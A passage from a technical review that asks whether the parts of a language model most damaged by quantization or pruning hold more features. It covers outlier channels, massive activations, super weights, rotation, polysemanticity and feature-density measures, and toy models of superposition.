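If the 0.70 in the row were 7.0 instead, the step at 4 bits would grow from 0.1 to 1.0, and every other weight would round to zero. Storing the 7.0 separately would shrink the step to about 0.029 and, with the inputs in the table, reduce the third weight's error from 2.0 to about 0.57. The original neuron responds to the same things whether or not the 7.0 is stored separately, so the difference in how fragile it looks comes only from the storage format.

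Very large inputs cause a different problem. Dettmers and colleagues reported in 2022 that models above roughly 6 billion parameters have a few channels whose values are about 100 times the typical size. Researchers call them "outlier features", but they are coordinates of the hidden state and needn't correspond to features in the sense used here, so "outlier channels" is a safer name. An error in a weight that multiplies such a channel changes the output about 100 times as much as the same error in a typical weight, or about 10,000 times as much if the profile uses squared error.

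Outlier channels have large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked for channels whose values exceed 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of the tokens. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these channels contained the very largest values, which occur at only a few tokens.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

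Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2. If that whole hidden state were stored at 8 bits with one shared step size, the step would be about 20.6 and all but about a hundred values would round to zero.

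When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values to zero in the layer where they first appear, perplexity became too large to compute. When they instead set the values to their average over 100 texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The model depends on these values being present but hardly uses their variation from text to text. These four activations are among the most fragile parts anyone has found in a language model, yet they carry almost no information about the text because they are nearly the same for every input.

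How they arise points the same way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early blocks, usually in the MLP. For the tokens concerned, the SiLU function barely alters the gate values, so the MLP multiplies two nearly linear readings of its input. In the affected channels, the result comes close to

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s^\top\tilde h)^2$$

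where *h̃* is the normalised input, *s* is a single direction that these channels share and λₖ is very large. The channel's enormous value thus depends on one direction, which is the opposite of what crowding would predict. More than 98% of the vocabulary triggers the spike when it comes first in the text, so the trigger is mostly a matter of position.

The spike stays in the residual stream until late blocks cancel it. Each attention block normalises its input, which divides the spiking token's vector by its huge length and leaves almost the same vector every time. This makes it easy for many attention heads to give the token most of their attention, whatever its content, and such a token is called an attention sink. A head's attention must add up to 1, so attention that isn't useful on other tokens can go to the sink.

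Researchers still disagree about how closely spikes and sinks depend on each other. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) treats sinks as a consequence of the spikes, and *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that spikes come two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. But sinks can form without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation:

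| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, but normalising only queries and keys on the way in | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function applied to each value | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The spikes shrank by a factor of 7 to 41, and the models predicted text just as well. Retraining may also have changed the features, so this doesn't isolate the spikes perfectly. The result still makes it hard to argue that a model has spikes because it has a lot to represent. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also notes that massive activations don't form in models with explicit, learnable attention biases.

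Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that spikes also push a network's internal states away from the points where its neurons switch on or off, so small disturbances have less effect. In Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest activations cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1% and the share of predictions that survived a small deliberate disturbance from 6.6% to 1.0%. Zeroing six random activations left accuracy at 40.6%. If they are right, some of the harm from removing a spike comes from other neurons losing their stability.

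### Super weights

Sometimes a model's fragility comes from a single weight. Yu and colleagues zeroed one weight in a down projection near the start of Llama-7B, and the model could no longer produce sensible text. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than this one, did little harm. They call such a weight a super weight, and most of the models they examined had three or fewer.

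The super weight works mainly by creating a massive activation. A large MLP value is multiplied by this large weight, and the product enters the residual stream. Three studies place this in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B. Yu and colleagues list a super weight there that writes to channel 2533, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in the same channel from that layer on, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the spike to the layer's MLP. But the activation explains only part of the super weight's effect. Yu and colleagues found that removing Llama-7B's super weight cut average accuracy on seven tasks from 70% to 35%, and restoring the activation raised it only to 50%.

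Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test with the published coordinates, and perplexity became drastically worse in all five models. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights they could find, with no effect.

| Model | What researchers zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
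| Llama-7B | One super weight | 5.67 | 1,211 |
| Llama-7B | The 7,000 largest other weights | 5.67 | 6.08 |
| OLMo-1B | Two super weights | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | The two largest weights | 12.21 | 12.21 |

The Qwen weights were larger than OLMo's (1.20 against 0.83), so size alone doesn't make a weight a super weight. But the lack of harm doesn't prove that Qwen2.5 has no super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues didn't use Yu and colleagues' detection method on the five models that showed no harm. That method looks for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down projection.

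Super weights also seem to depend on architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes its output repetitive and uninformative. In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) narrowed the cause to single weights inside three experts of a Qwen3 model. The other mixture-of-experts models Wesel tested also had activation spikes, but they still wrote coherently without the suspected weights.

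A super weight can make a neuron profile misleading. If each row of a weight matrix counts as a neuron, the down projection row that contains the super weight will rank at or near the top because of a single entry, which helps produce a nearly constant value. Someone who looked for crowded features there would mostly be studying how the model marks the beginning of a text.

### Rotating the outliers away

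Engineers can remove many outliers without changing what the model computes. Let *Q* be a rotation, a matrix that preserves lengths and whose transpose undoes it. Then

$$Wh=(WQ^\top)(Qh)$$

so a matrix that reads a rotated vector gives the old output if engineers rotate its rows to match. The usual normalisation only divides a vector by its length and multiplies by a constant, and rotation doesn't alter length. Its learned scale factors can move into the next matrix, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues note. It is therefore possible to rotate the entire residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and end up with the same model apart from tiny numerical errors. Yu and colleagues cite several methods from 2023 and 2024 that use rotations to reduce activation outliers.

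Rotation helps by spreading an outlier over many coordinates. Four coordinates are too few. After a suitable rotation, the four-weight row containing 7.0 still has a largest entry of 3.6, and its total rounding error is no smaller. Real rows are much longer. In a row of 4,096 weights, where one is 7.0 and the rest are about 0.1 in size with random signs, the 4-bit step before rotation is 1.0. Everything except the outlier rounds to zero, so the average squared error is about 0.01 per weight. A rotation that mixes all the coordinates equally reduces the outlier's contribution to 7.0/64, or about 0.11, in each coordinate. The largest entry is then around 0.5, the step is about 0.07, and the average squared error falls to about 0.0004.

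Suppose the row belongs to a gate neuron. The rotation doesn't change the neuron's output on any text, so the neuron responds to the same features and is exactly as polysemantic as before. But its rounding error is about 25 times smaller, so whatever fragility the rotation removed can't have been a sign of the neuron's features.

Under the same test, magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT scores all change with rotation, and so does the damage from RTN. But ablating a whole gate neuron does the same harm before and after rotation, because the rotation stops before SiLU, which acts on each gate value separately. Rotation spreads a super weight, a huge entry in the down projection, across thousands of modest entries, and zeroing any one of them should do little. The model still depends on the spike, but no longer through a single weight.

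The retraining experiments make it less plausible that, because training settled on the original coordinates, the location of an outlier might still be a clue to what the model represents. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned off weight decay, a routine setting that discourages large weights, the largest activation grew from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.4, meaning the model's predictions got slightly worse. The model is therefore unlikely to have represented three times as much.

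Outliers don't explain all fragility. Zhang and colleagues found that quantizing some layers with few outlier weights still raised perplexity a lot. A profile made after rotation would be much better for looking for an effect of features, although a layer's position would still influence the profile.

### Neurons in 4-bit and 8-bit models

Ordinary quantization may also disturb neurons too little to reveal differences between them. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared neurons in several models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using their values just after the activation function in the first, middle and last blocks. They counted a neuron as dead if its value stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on the whole dataset or, in OPT-6.7B, if it was always exactly zero. They counted a neuron as salient if its estimated contribution to a prediction exceeded 80% of the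 largest contribution in the layer.

| Model | Dead neurons in the first block at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | Salient neurons in the three blocks at 16 / 8 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 23.35 / 23.45 / 23.43% | – |
| Phi-2 | 21.51 / 21.52 / 21.46% | 966 / 1,154 / 1,104 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.05% | 1,280 / 1,279 / 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 / 0 / 0% | 4,111 / 3,878 / 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.02% | 1,487 / 1,479 / 1,113 |

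The number of dead neurons stayed almost the same, and Singh and Sajjad saw no drastic change overall. Accuracy usually fell by only 1–4%, though Phi-2 lost 17% on film reviews at 8 bits. A neuron profile made at these settings would therefore probably show too little damage to rank the neurons. Singh and Sajjad didn't test below 4 bits.

The steady count of dead neurons is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because different neurons may have been dead each time, and Llama, Qwen and Mistral had almost none to begin with. The number of salient neurons was less stable. In Mistral's first block, it fell from 513 at 16 bits to 142 at 4 bits, while the share of dead neurons stayed at 0.02%. This drop is also hard to interpret, because the threshold for salience depends on the largest contribution, so a few neurons that gain influence can push many others below it.

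Redundancy further complicates a neuron profile. At full precision, Phi-2 had 907,352 pairs of neurons with a correlation above 0.8. If two neurons carry much the same signal, compressing one leaves the other intact, so both may look robust regardless of how many features they respond to.

Dead neurons could also make fragility correlate with the number of features across a block, even if the two are unrelated among the active neurons. More than a fifth of the neurons in the first blocks of OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 are dead. Rounding them should do almost no harm and they represent almost nothing, so they would rank at the bottom on both measures. A fair test has to exclude them.

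## How are polysemanticity and feature density measured?

To test whether fragile parts of a model hold more features, researchers need to compare its sensitivity profile with a ranking of its neurons by polysemanticity or its layers by feature density. Either ranking would be easy to produce from a complete list of the model's features, but nobody has one. Researchers rely on substitutes, and some errors in those substitutes could create a false link between the ranking and fragility or hide a real one.

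### Selectivity for known categories

Some of the simplest measures come from image classifiers, where every picture has a label. One is class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS):

$$\mathrm{CCMAS}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

Here μ_A is a unit's mean activation on images from the class that activates it most, and μ_¬A is its mean activation on all other images. Another measure, precision, is the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that come from a single class. Both measures take little compute because one run over the labelled images scores every unit.

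*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared such measures on the image classifier AlexNet. Of 2,239 units in one layer, 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit in another layer looked like a detector for monarch butterflies, with a CCMAS of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98, meaning that 59 of its top 60 images were monarchs. But those 59 were a small share of the 1,241 monarch images, 72 of which didn't activate the unit at all.

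CCMAS also barely detects polysemanticity. Suppose a unit responds with a value of 10 to two unrelated classes out of 1,000, all equally common, and with zero to the rest. Its mean outside the favourite class is about 0.01, so its CCMAS is 9.99/10.01, or 0.998, almost the same as for a unit that responds to one class. Precision would show the difference better, at about 0.5. But neither measure transfers easily to language models, because no set of labels covers everything a neuron might respond to in text.

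### Grouping the texts that activate a neuron

Without labels, researchers can collect the texts that activate a neuron strongly and see whether they fall into separate groups. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, represents each text by

$$e = h\odot w$$

where *h* is the vector that enters the MLP and *w* is the neuron's row of input weights. The entries of *e* add up to the neuron's value before the activation function, so two texts that activate the neuron through different weights get different vectors. The number of clusters, or the average distance between texts, then serves as a measure of polysemanticity. Collecting the texts for all of GPT-2 small's neurons took a few hours on one GPU.

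The number of clusters depends on how far apart two groups must be to count as separate. One neuron in GPT-2's seventh layer had six clusters, but two of them concerned numbers of events. A small sample can also miss a rare behaviour. Foote found a neuron whose main behaviour was almost 50 times as common as its second. At that ratio, a random sample of 20 activating texts would miss the second behaviour about two thirds of the time, and a sample of 100 would miss it about 14% of the time.

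This measure has another weakness when it is compared with fragility. Rotating the residual stream leaves a neuron's output unchanged but changes the individual entries of *e*. An outlier channel could dominate the vectors and make unrelated texts look alike. The channels that make some weights fragile could therefore also make the neurons that take input from them look monosemantic.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that groups the texts by meaning instead. It samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters and has a language model label each cluster. The less alike the five labels are, the more polysemantic the neuron. Applying the method to all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B would require about 2.3 million labels.

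The labels don't always describe the neuron well. One check measured how reliably text written to fit a label activated the neuron more than ordinary text did, where 0.5 is chance. The average over the five labels was 0.65 for GPT-2 XL but only 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B. For the Llama neurons, differences between labels may therefore be weak evidence of differences between features. Across the models tested, polysemanticity showed no consistent trend with depth.

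### Scoring explanations

Another approach is to check whether one short explanation can account for a neuron's behaviour. OpenAI scored GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons this way in 2023, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises. GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activation on each token of new text from the explanation alone, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Only about 1,000 neurons (0.3%) scored 0.8 or more.

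A low score can mean that the neuron responds to several things, but it can also mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern. The pattern may not have a name, since Barez and colleagues allow for concepts with no natural human description. A high score is ambiguous too, because a polysemantic neuron can score well if its explanation lists everything it responds to. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) split a neuron's activating texts into groups and refined an explanation of each, which raised the correlation well above that of explanations written in a single pass.

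The scores are also noisy. For example, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), an SAE feature in Pythia-160M received nearly identical explanations, all about algebraic equations, from five samples of the same corpus, but its scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. A simpler test, in which a language model picks out the texts that activate the feature, gave 0.650 every time.

But a stable score isn't necessarily informative. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAE features from trained models and from models with randomised weights get similar scores on a related test. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), neurons from dense models averaged between 0.565 and 0.667 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, while neurons from a model built to activate sparsely averaged 0.866. Because the dense models' averages are so close to chance,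 much of the difference between individual neurons in a dense model could be noise.

Simulating activations token by token is also expensive. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used the method on every neuron in only one model because of limits on money and time.

### Counting dictionary entries for each neuron

If an SAE has learned to rebuild a layer's neuron activations, researchers can count how many of its features involve a given neuron. Each feature's direction has one entry per neuron, called its loading. For neuron *j*, they can count the loadings above some threshold, or avoid a threshold with an effective count:

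$$n_j=\frac{\big(\sum_i d_{ji}^2\big)^2}{\sum_i d_{ji}^4}$$

where *d*ⱼᵢ is the loading of feature *i* on neuron *j*. For loadings of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.05 gives four features, a threshold of 0.5 gives one, and the effective count is about 1.1. Two equal loadings give an effective count of exactly 2.

One dictionary covers every neuron in the layer, so measuring each neuron takes little compute once the SAE is trained. Most of the compute goes into training, and the studies of seed dependence below used between one and eight billion tokens for a typical SAE. Faults in the dictionary also affect the count. If a larger dictionary splits one feature into ten slightly different versions, the neuron's effective count can rise tenfold although the neuron hasn't changed.

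### Words with several senses

A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about both loans and rivers may be responding to the word rather than to two unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, April 2026) reports that standard scores do not separate these two cases. It compares MLP activations for 407 ambiguous words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Two sentences that used the same word in different senses activated more similar sets of neurons than two that expressed the same sense with different words. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared sense.

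Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic shared a word form. Ait Hou and Hwa say this figure is not the share of all polysemanticity that is spurious. When they corrected the scores for GPT-2, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons were no longer flagged. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covers only the 50 neurons that most reliably detect each word.

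The effect shrinks with depth, which is a bigger problem for comparisons between layers. The extra overlap from sharing a word rather than a meaning fell from 74% of the full range in GPT-2's early layers to 29% in its late ones. Early layers would therefore look more polysemantic than they should. Early layers were also the most fragile in Harma and colleagues' profiles of Llama and Mistral, so ambiguous words alone could produce a correlation between fragility and measured polysemanticity.

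SAEs don't remove the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on ambiguous words responded about equally to both senses, and a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result. But some of these features may not be word detectors. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example responds to 232 ambiguous words and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature that fires this often would probably respond about equally to both senses of most words, whatever it represents.

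### Counting a layer's features

The simplest measure of a layer's feature density is the number of dictionary entries that fire on a sample of text (the "live" entries) divided by the layer's number of dimensions. It counts an entry that fires once in a million tokens the same as one that fires constantly. The dictionary's size also caps the measure. If two layers have dictionaries of the same size and every entry is live, they get the same density even if one layer has far more features.

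The effective count that Bereska and colleagues use gives less weight to rare and weak features. If *p*ᵢ is feature *i*'s share of all SAE activation, the count is

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares give *F* = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. An early MLP layer of Pythia-70M with 512 dimensions had about 21,000 live entries, or 41 per dimension. Bereska and colleagues give this layer's effective count as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, which would be 11 or 20 per dimension.

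Bereska and colleagues tested the method on 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features into five neurons. Counts from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' own weights. In another small network, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on activation was strong enough. With a weak penalty the count kept rising, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. They therefore recommend comparing only counts made with identical settings.

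A single dominant feature can distort the count even when the settings are identical. Suppose that 1,000 features share activation equally, so *F* is 1,000. Adding one feature that takes half of all the activation lowers *F* to about 63, although the layer now has 1,001 features. A massive activation at the start of each text could have this effect and make a fragile layer look sparse, unless researchers exclude the starting tokens.

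Effective rank takes less compute because it needs no dictionary. It is usually the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, which Zhang and colleagues also used in their score for weight matrices. Here, researchers compute it from a layer's activations. Like the weight-matrix score, it can reveal unused space in a layer but can't detect superposition.

A layer's feature count and its neurons' polysemanticity may move in opposite directions. Earlier work found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, spreads each feature over more neurons. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout also cut the effective number of features by up to half, perhaps because the redundant copies used up the available space.

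### Different dictionaries from the same data

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn substantially different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They counted two features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%, and about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of eight others.

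The SAE's training objective has many local optima, and the seed helps determine which one training reaches. A larger dictionary can divide the same activations in more ways, and the overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew. Many of the unshared features still had good explanations, so each dictionary lacked features that the other contained.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The type of SAE made a large difference:

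| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a penalty on activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK, keeping only the largest activations | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

About 8% of TopK features remained unstable even after training on ten billion tokens. These features fired less often, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The seed mostly seems to change how an SAE divides that region into individual features.

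This instability is worse for neuron measures than for layer measures, because two dictionaries that divide a region differently can assign different features to a particular neuron even when the layer's total stays the same. Neither study reports whether the ranking of layers by density changes with the seed. Still, Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in early layers and in the last one, where Li and colleagues found Llama-3-8B most fragile, so feature measurements may be least reliable in the layers researchers would study if they followed a fragility profile.

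### A withdrawn layer gradient

A difference between layers can also come from how researchers set up a model and count its features. In November, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* to withdraw their finding of a polysemanticity gradient in a small stock-market model built on Mamba, an architecture that processes sequences without attention. An earlier version of the paper had reported 251 polysemantic features in the second of six layers and a shift to 66 monosemantic ones in the last.

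That model was trained partly to predict whether the market was rising, falling or moving sideways, and its inputs included three variables that helped define those labels. Roy and colleagues removed both sources of leakage and retrained it. Every layer then had 67 to 69 live features, whose activations had an effective rank of about 2. A classifier that identified the market's state from SAE features fell from a perfect F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to 0.398. The same method scored 0.364 on an untrained model.

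Roy and colleagues also blame their counting method. They had called a feature polysemantic if the spread of its activity across the three market states exceeded a fixed threshold, and monosemantic if the spread fell below a second threshold. But even with the old thresholds, the retrained model has no gradient, with 64 to 68 polysemantic features in every layer, so leakage seems to have mattered more. The definition is also flawed because a feature that responds only to trading volume would count as polysemantic if it fired equally often in all three states.

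The result provides little direct evidence about language models, but its controls would also be useful for studying them. An untrained model shows how much structure a measure detects before any training, and continuous scores keep small differences near a threshold from looking like a qualitative change.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Even a strong link between fragility and features would look weak if researchers measured either one unreliably. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than random error. If the errors in two measures are independent, the expected correlation is

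$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two reliabilities. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.6, the reliability of the fragility scores is 0.7 and that of the feature measure is 0.5. The observed correlation would be 0.6 × √0.35, or about 0.35. Fragility would then seem to account for about 13% of the variation in features, when the true figure is 36%.

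With only 32 layers, a correlation must be at least about 0.35 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A study with these reliabilities would detect the link about half the time, compared with about 96% of the time if the measures were perfect. Comparing thousands of neurons would make the link easier to detect, but the measured correlation would be just as weak.

Repeating the noisier measurement and averaging the results makes it more reliable. If one dictionary gives a reliability of 0.5, the average over four with independent errors has a reliability of 0.8, which would raise the expected correlation to about 0.45. Averaging can't remove errors that every dictionary shares, such as those from ambiguous words. If those shared errors also correlate with fragility, the observed correlation could be higher than the true one.

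## Why might fragile parts carry more features, and why might they not?

Crowding could make a layer fragile in a way that is easiest to see in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, whose features are all known. It squeezes *n* feature values, the entries of a vector *x*, through a layer with only *m* dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Column *W*ᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature *i*, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Each feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance *I*ᵢ that the researchers choose for each feature:

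$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

If two features' directions overlap, activating one feature also changes the readout of the other, which is called interference. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias *b* also removes small positive interference. Larger positive interference gets through, so *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap as the harmful kind.

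Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, which they call its capacity:

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum includes feature *i* itself, so a feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions.

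Take the pentagon, with five directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart in two dimensions. Each feature overlaps by cos 72° = 0.31 with its two neighbours and by cos 144° = −0.81 with the two features on the far side. Its capacity is

$$C=\frac{1}{1+2(0.31)^2+2(0.81)^2}=\frac{1}{2.5}=0.4$$

Two orthogonal features in the same space have a capacity of 1 each. The total is 2 in both cases, so the crowding shows up only in the capacity per feature.

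### What a rounding error does

Suppose that rounding shifts the first coordinate of *h* by *e*, and that feature 1 points along that axis.

| | Two orthogonal features | Five features at 72° |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each readout | *e*, 0 | *e*, 0.31*e*, −0.81*e*, −0.81*e*, 0.31*e* |
| Sum of squared changes | *e*² | 2.5*e*² |
| Average per feature | 0.5*e*² | 0.5*e*² |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.35 |

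The error reaches one feature in the orthogonal layer and all five in the packed one. The total squared change is 2.5 times as large in the packed layer, which matches the ratio of the two feature densities. But the average change per feature is the same, so the packed layer's total is larger only because it has more features. The ReLU also removes some of the change, which cuts the ratio from 2.5 to 2 if one feature is active at a time.

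If the two orthogonal directions turn by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example of polysemanticity without superposition, the same error changes each readout by 0.71*e*, but the total squared error is still *e*².

Each feature in the packed layer is more vulnerable because it has a smaller margin, which is how far its readout can fall before a later layer treats it as absent. Suppose that the later layer treats a feature as present if its readout is more than halfway from the highest inactive readout to the active one. With orthogonal features these readouts are 0 and 1, so the margin is 0.5. In the pentagon they are 0.31 and 1, so the margin is 0.35. An error of −0.4 on the first axis therefore switches feature 1 off in the pentagon but not in the orthogonal pair. With six features spaced 60 degrees apart, the margin is 0.25, half that of the orthogonal pair. Each extra bit roughly halves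 the rounding step, so the hexagon needs about one more bit than the orthogonal pair to be equally safe.

Training can recover part of the margin. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the best pentagon for inputs with one active feature. Its directions have a length of 1.17 and its bias is −0.28, so the active readout is 1.09, the neighbours' readouts are 0.14, and the margin is 0.47. But longer directions also magnify rounding errors, so the margin is only 0.40 in terms of *e*. If rounding errors grow in proportion to the activations, the margin falls back to 0.35.

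A packed layer can also fail without any rounding. If features 1 and 3 of the original pentagon are both fully active, each has a readout of only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, has 0.62. In Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, each feature was active 5% of the time. At that rate, about a tenth of the inputs with any active feature have at least two.

### Wider layers have more room

Features interfere with each other less in a layer with many dimensions than in one with two. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/64, so one active feature barely disturbs the others. Even 100 active features typically add up to an interference of about 0.16 in an unrelated readout. This interference depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the layer can represent, so a layer could gain thousands of rare features with little change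 in its margins.

Interference can also help instead of adding noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks in which correlated features overlap so that they reinforce each other. If two features always occur together and overlap by 0.3, each adds 0.3 to the other's readout, so packing them together widens the margin.

Crowded layers seem more vulnerable to errors designed to exploit the overlaps between their features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that as superposition formed in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to small deliberate disturbances. Rounding errors aren't designed to exploit these overlaps, and a random error in a layer with 4,096 dimensions moves any one readout by only about 1/64 of the error's length.

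### How many bits a computation needs

Layers also compute new features from old ones, and a counting argument gives the minimum number of bits this takes. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that must be able to put its features in any order, with the weights determining which order. There are 1,000! orders for 1,000 features, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,500. For 2,000 features, the minimum is about 19,100 bits.

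For a network that is a single 100 × 100 weight matrix, this comes to at least 0.85 bits per weight for 1,000 features and 1.9 for 2,000. So computing more features with a fixed number of weights takes more precision per weight, as the proposal requires. Adler and Shavit prove a similar bound for networks that detect pairs of features occurring together. With a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* such features, although they could store exponentially many.

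Adler and Shavit present this as a limit on quantization, pruning and other compression. Shi and colleagues object that the bound applies to an architecture that can perform every task in the family, while a particular trained network performs only one. Leaving all 1,000 features where they are is one of the 1,000! possible orders, but it takes almost no information to describe.

The bound is also very loose for real models. One MLP block in Llama-3-8B has about 176 million weights, which hold about 705 million bits at 4 bits each. By the same count, that is enough to specify any ordering of about 30 million features. Unless a block computes features on that scale, the bound gives no reason to expect damage at 4 bits. The bound doesn't cover features that only pass through the residual stream, because no weights have to compute them there.

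### Complexity and compressibility

Another argument for the link starts from how much the weights can vary before the loss gets noticeably worse. If many settings near the trained weights work about as well, a rounded copy will probably be one of them. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings that raise the loss by no more than ε. Apart from a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

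where *c* is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the model's complexity. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, a model with *d* weights has λ = *d*/2. Each weight that can vary freely lowers λ by a half. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use this to estimate how many bits each weight needs:

$$b\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

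For a tolerance of 0.01, a model with λ = *d*/2 needs about 3.3 bits per weight, and one with λ = *d*/4 needs about 1.7.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on training snapshots of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each snapshot, they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 (a 65% rise in perplexity). Snapshots with higher estimated coefficients needed finer grids, and within selected stretches of training a straight line explained at least 98% of the variation.

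This is good evidence about whole models but weaker evidence about their parts. The coefficient rose steadily during training in most of the models, and plotting grid size against training step gave similar curves. Anything else that grows during training might therefore fit as well. The estimate of λ also comes from varying the weights near their trained values and recording the average rise in loss. This is a kind of sensitivity test, so its agreement with rounding is less surprising.

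Chen and colleagues provide a link between the coefficient and features. They calculated its exact value for several solutions of the toy network with two dimensions and six possible features:

| Solution | Features with a direction | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | 7 | 0.069 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 5 | 8.5 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 8.5 | 0.048 |

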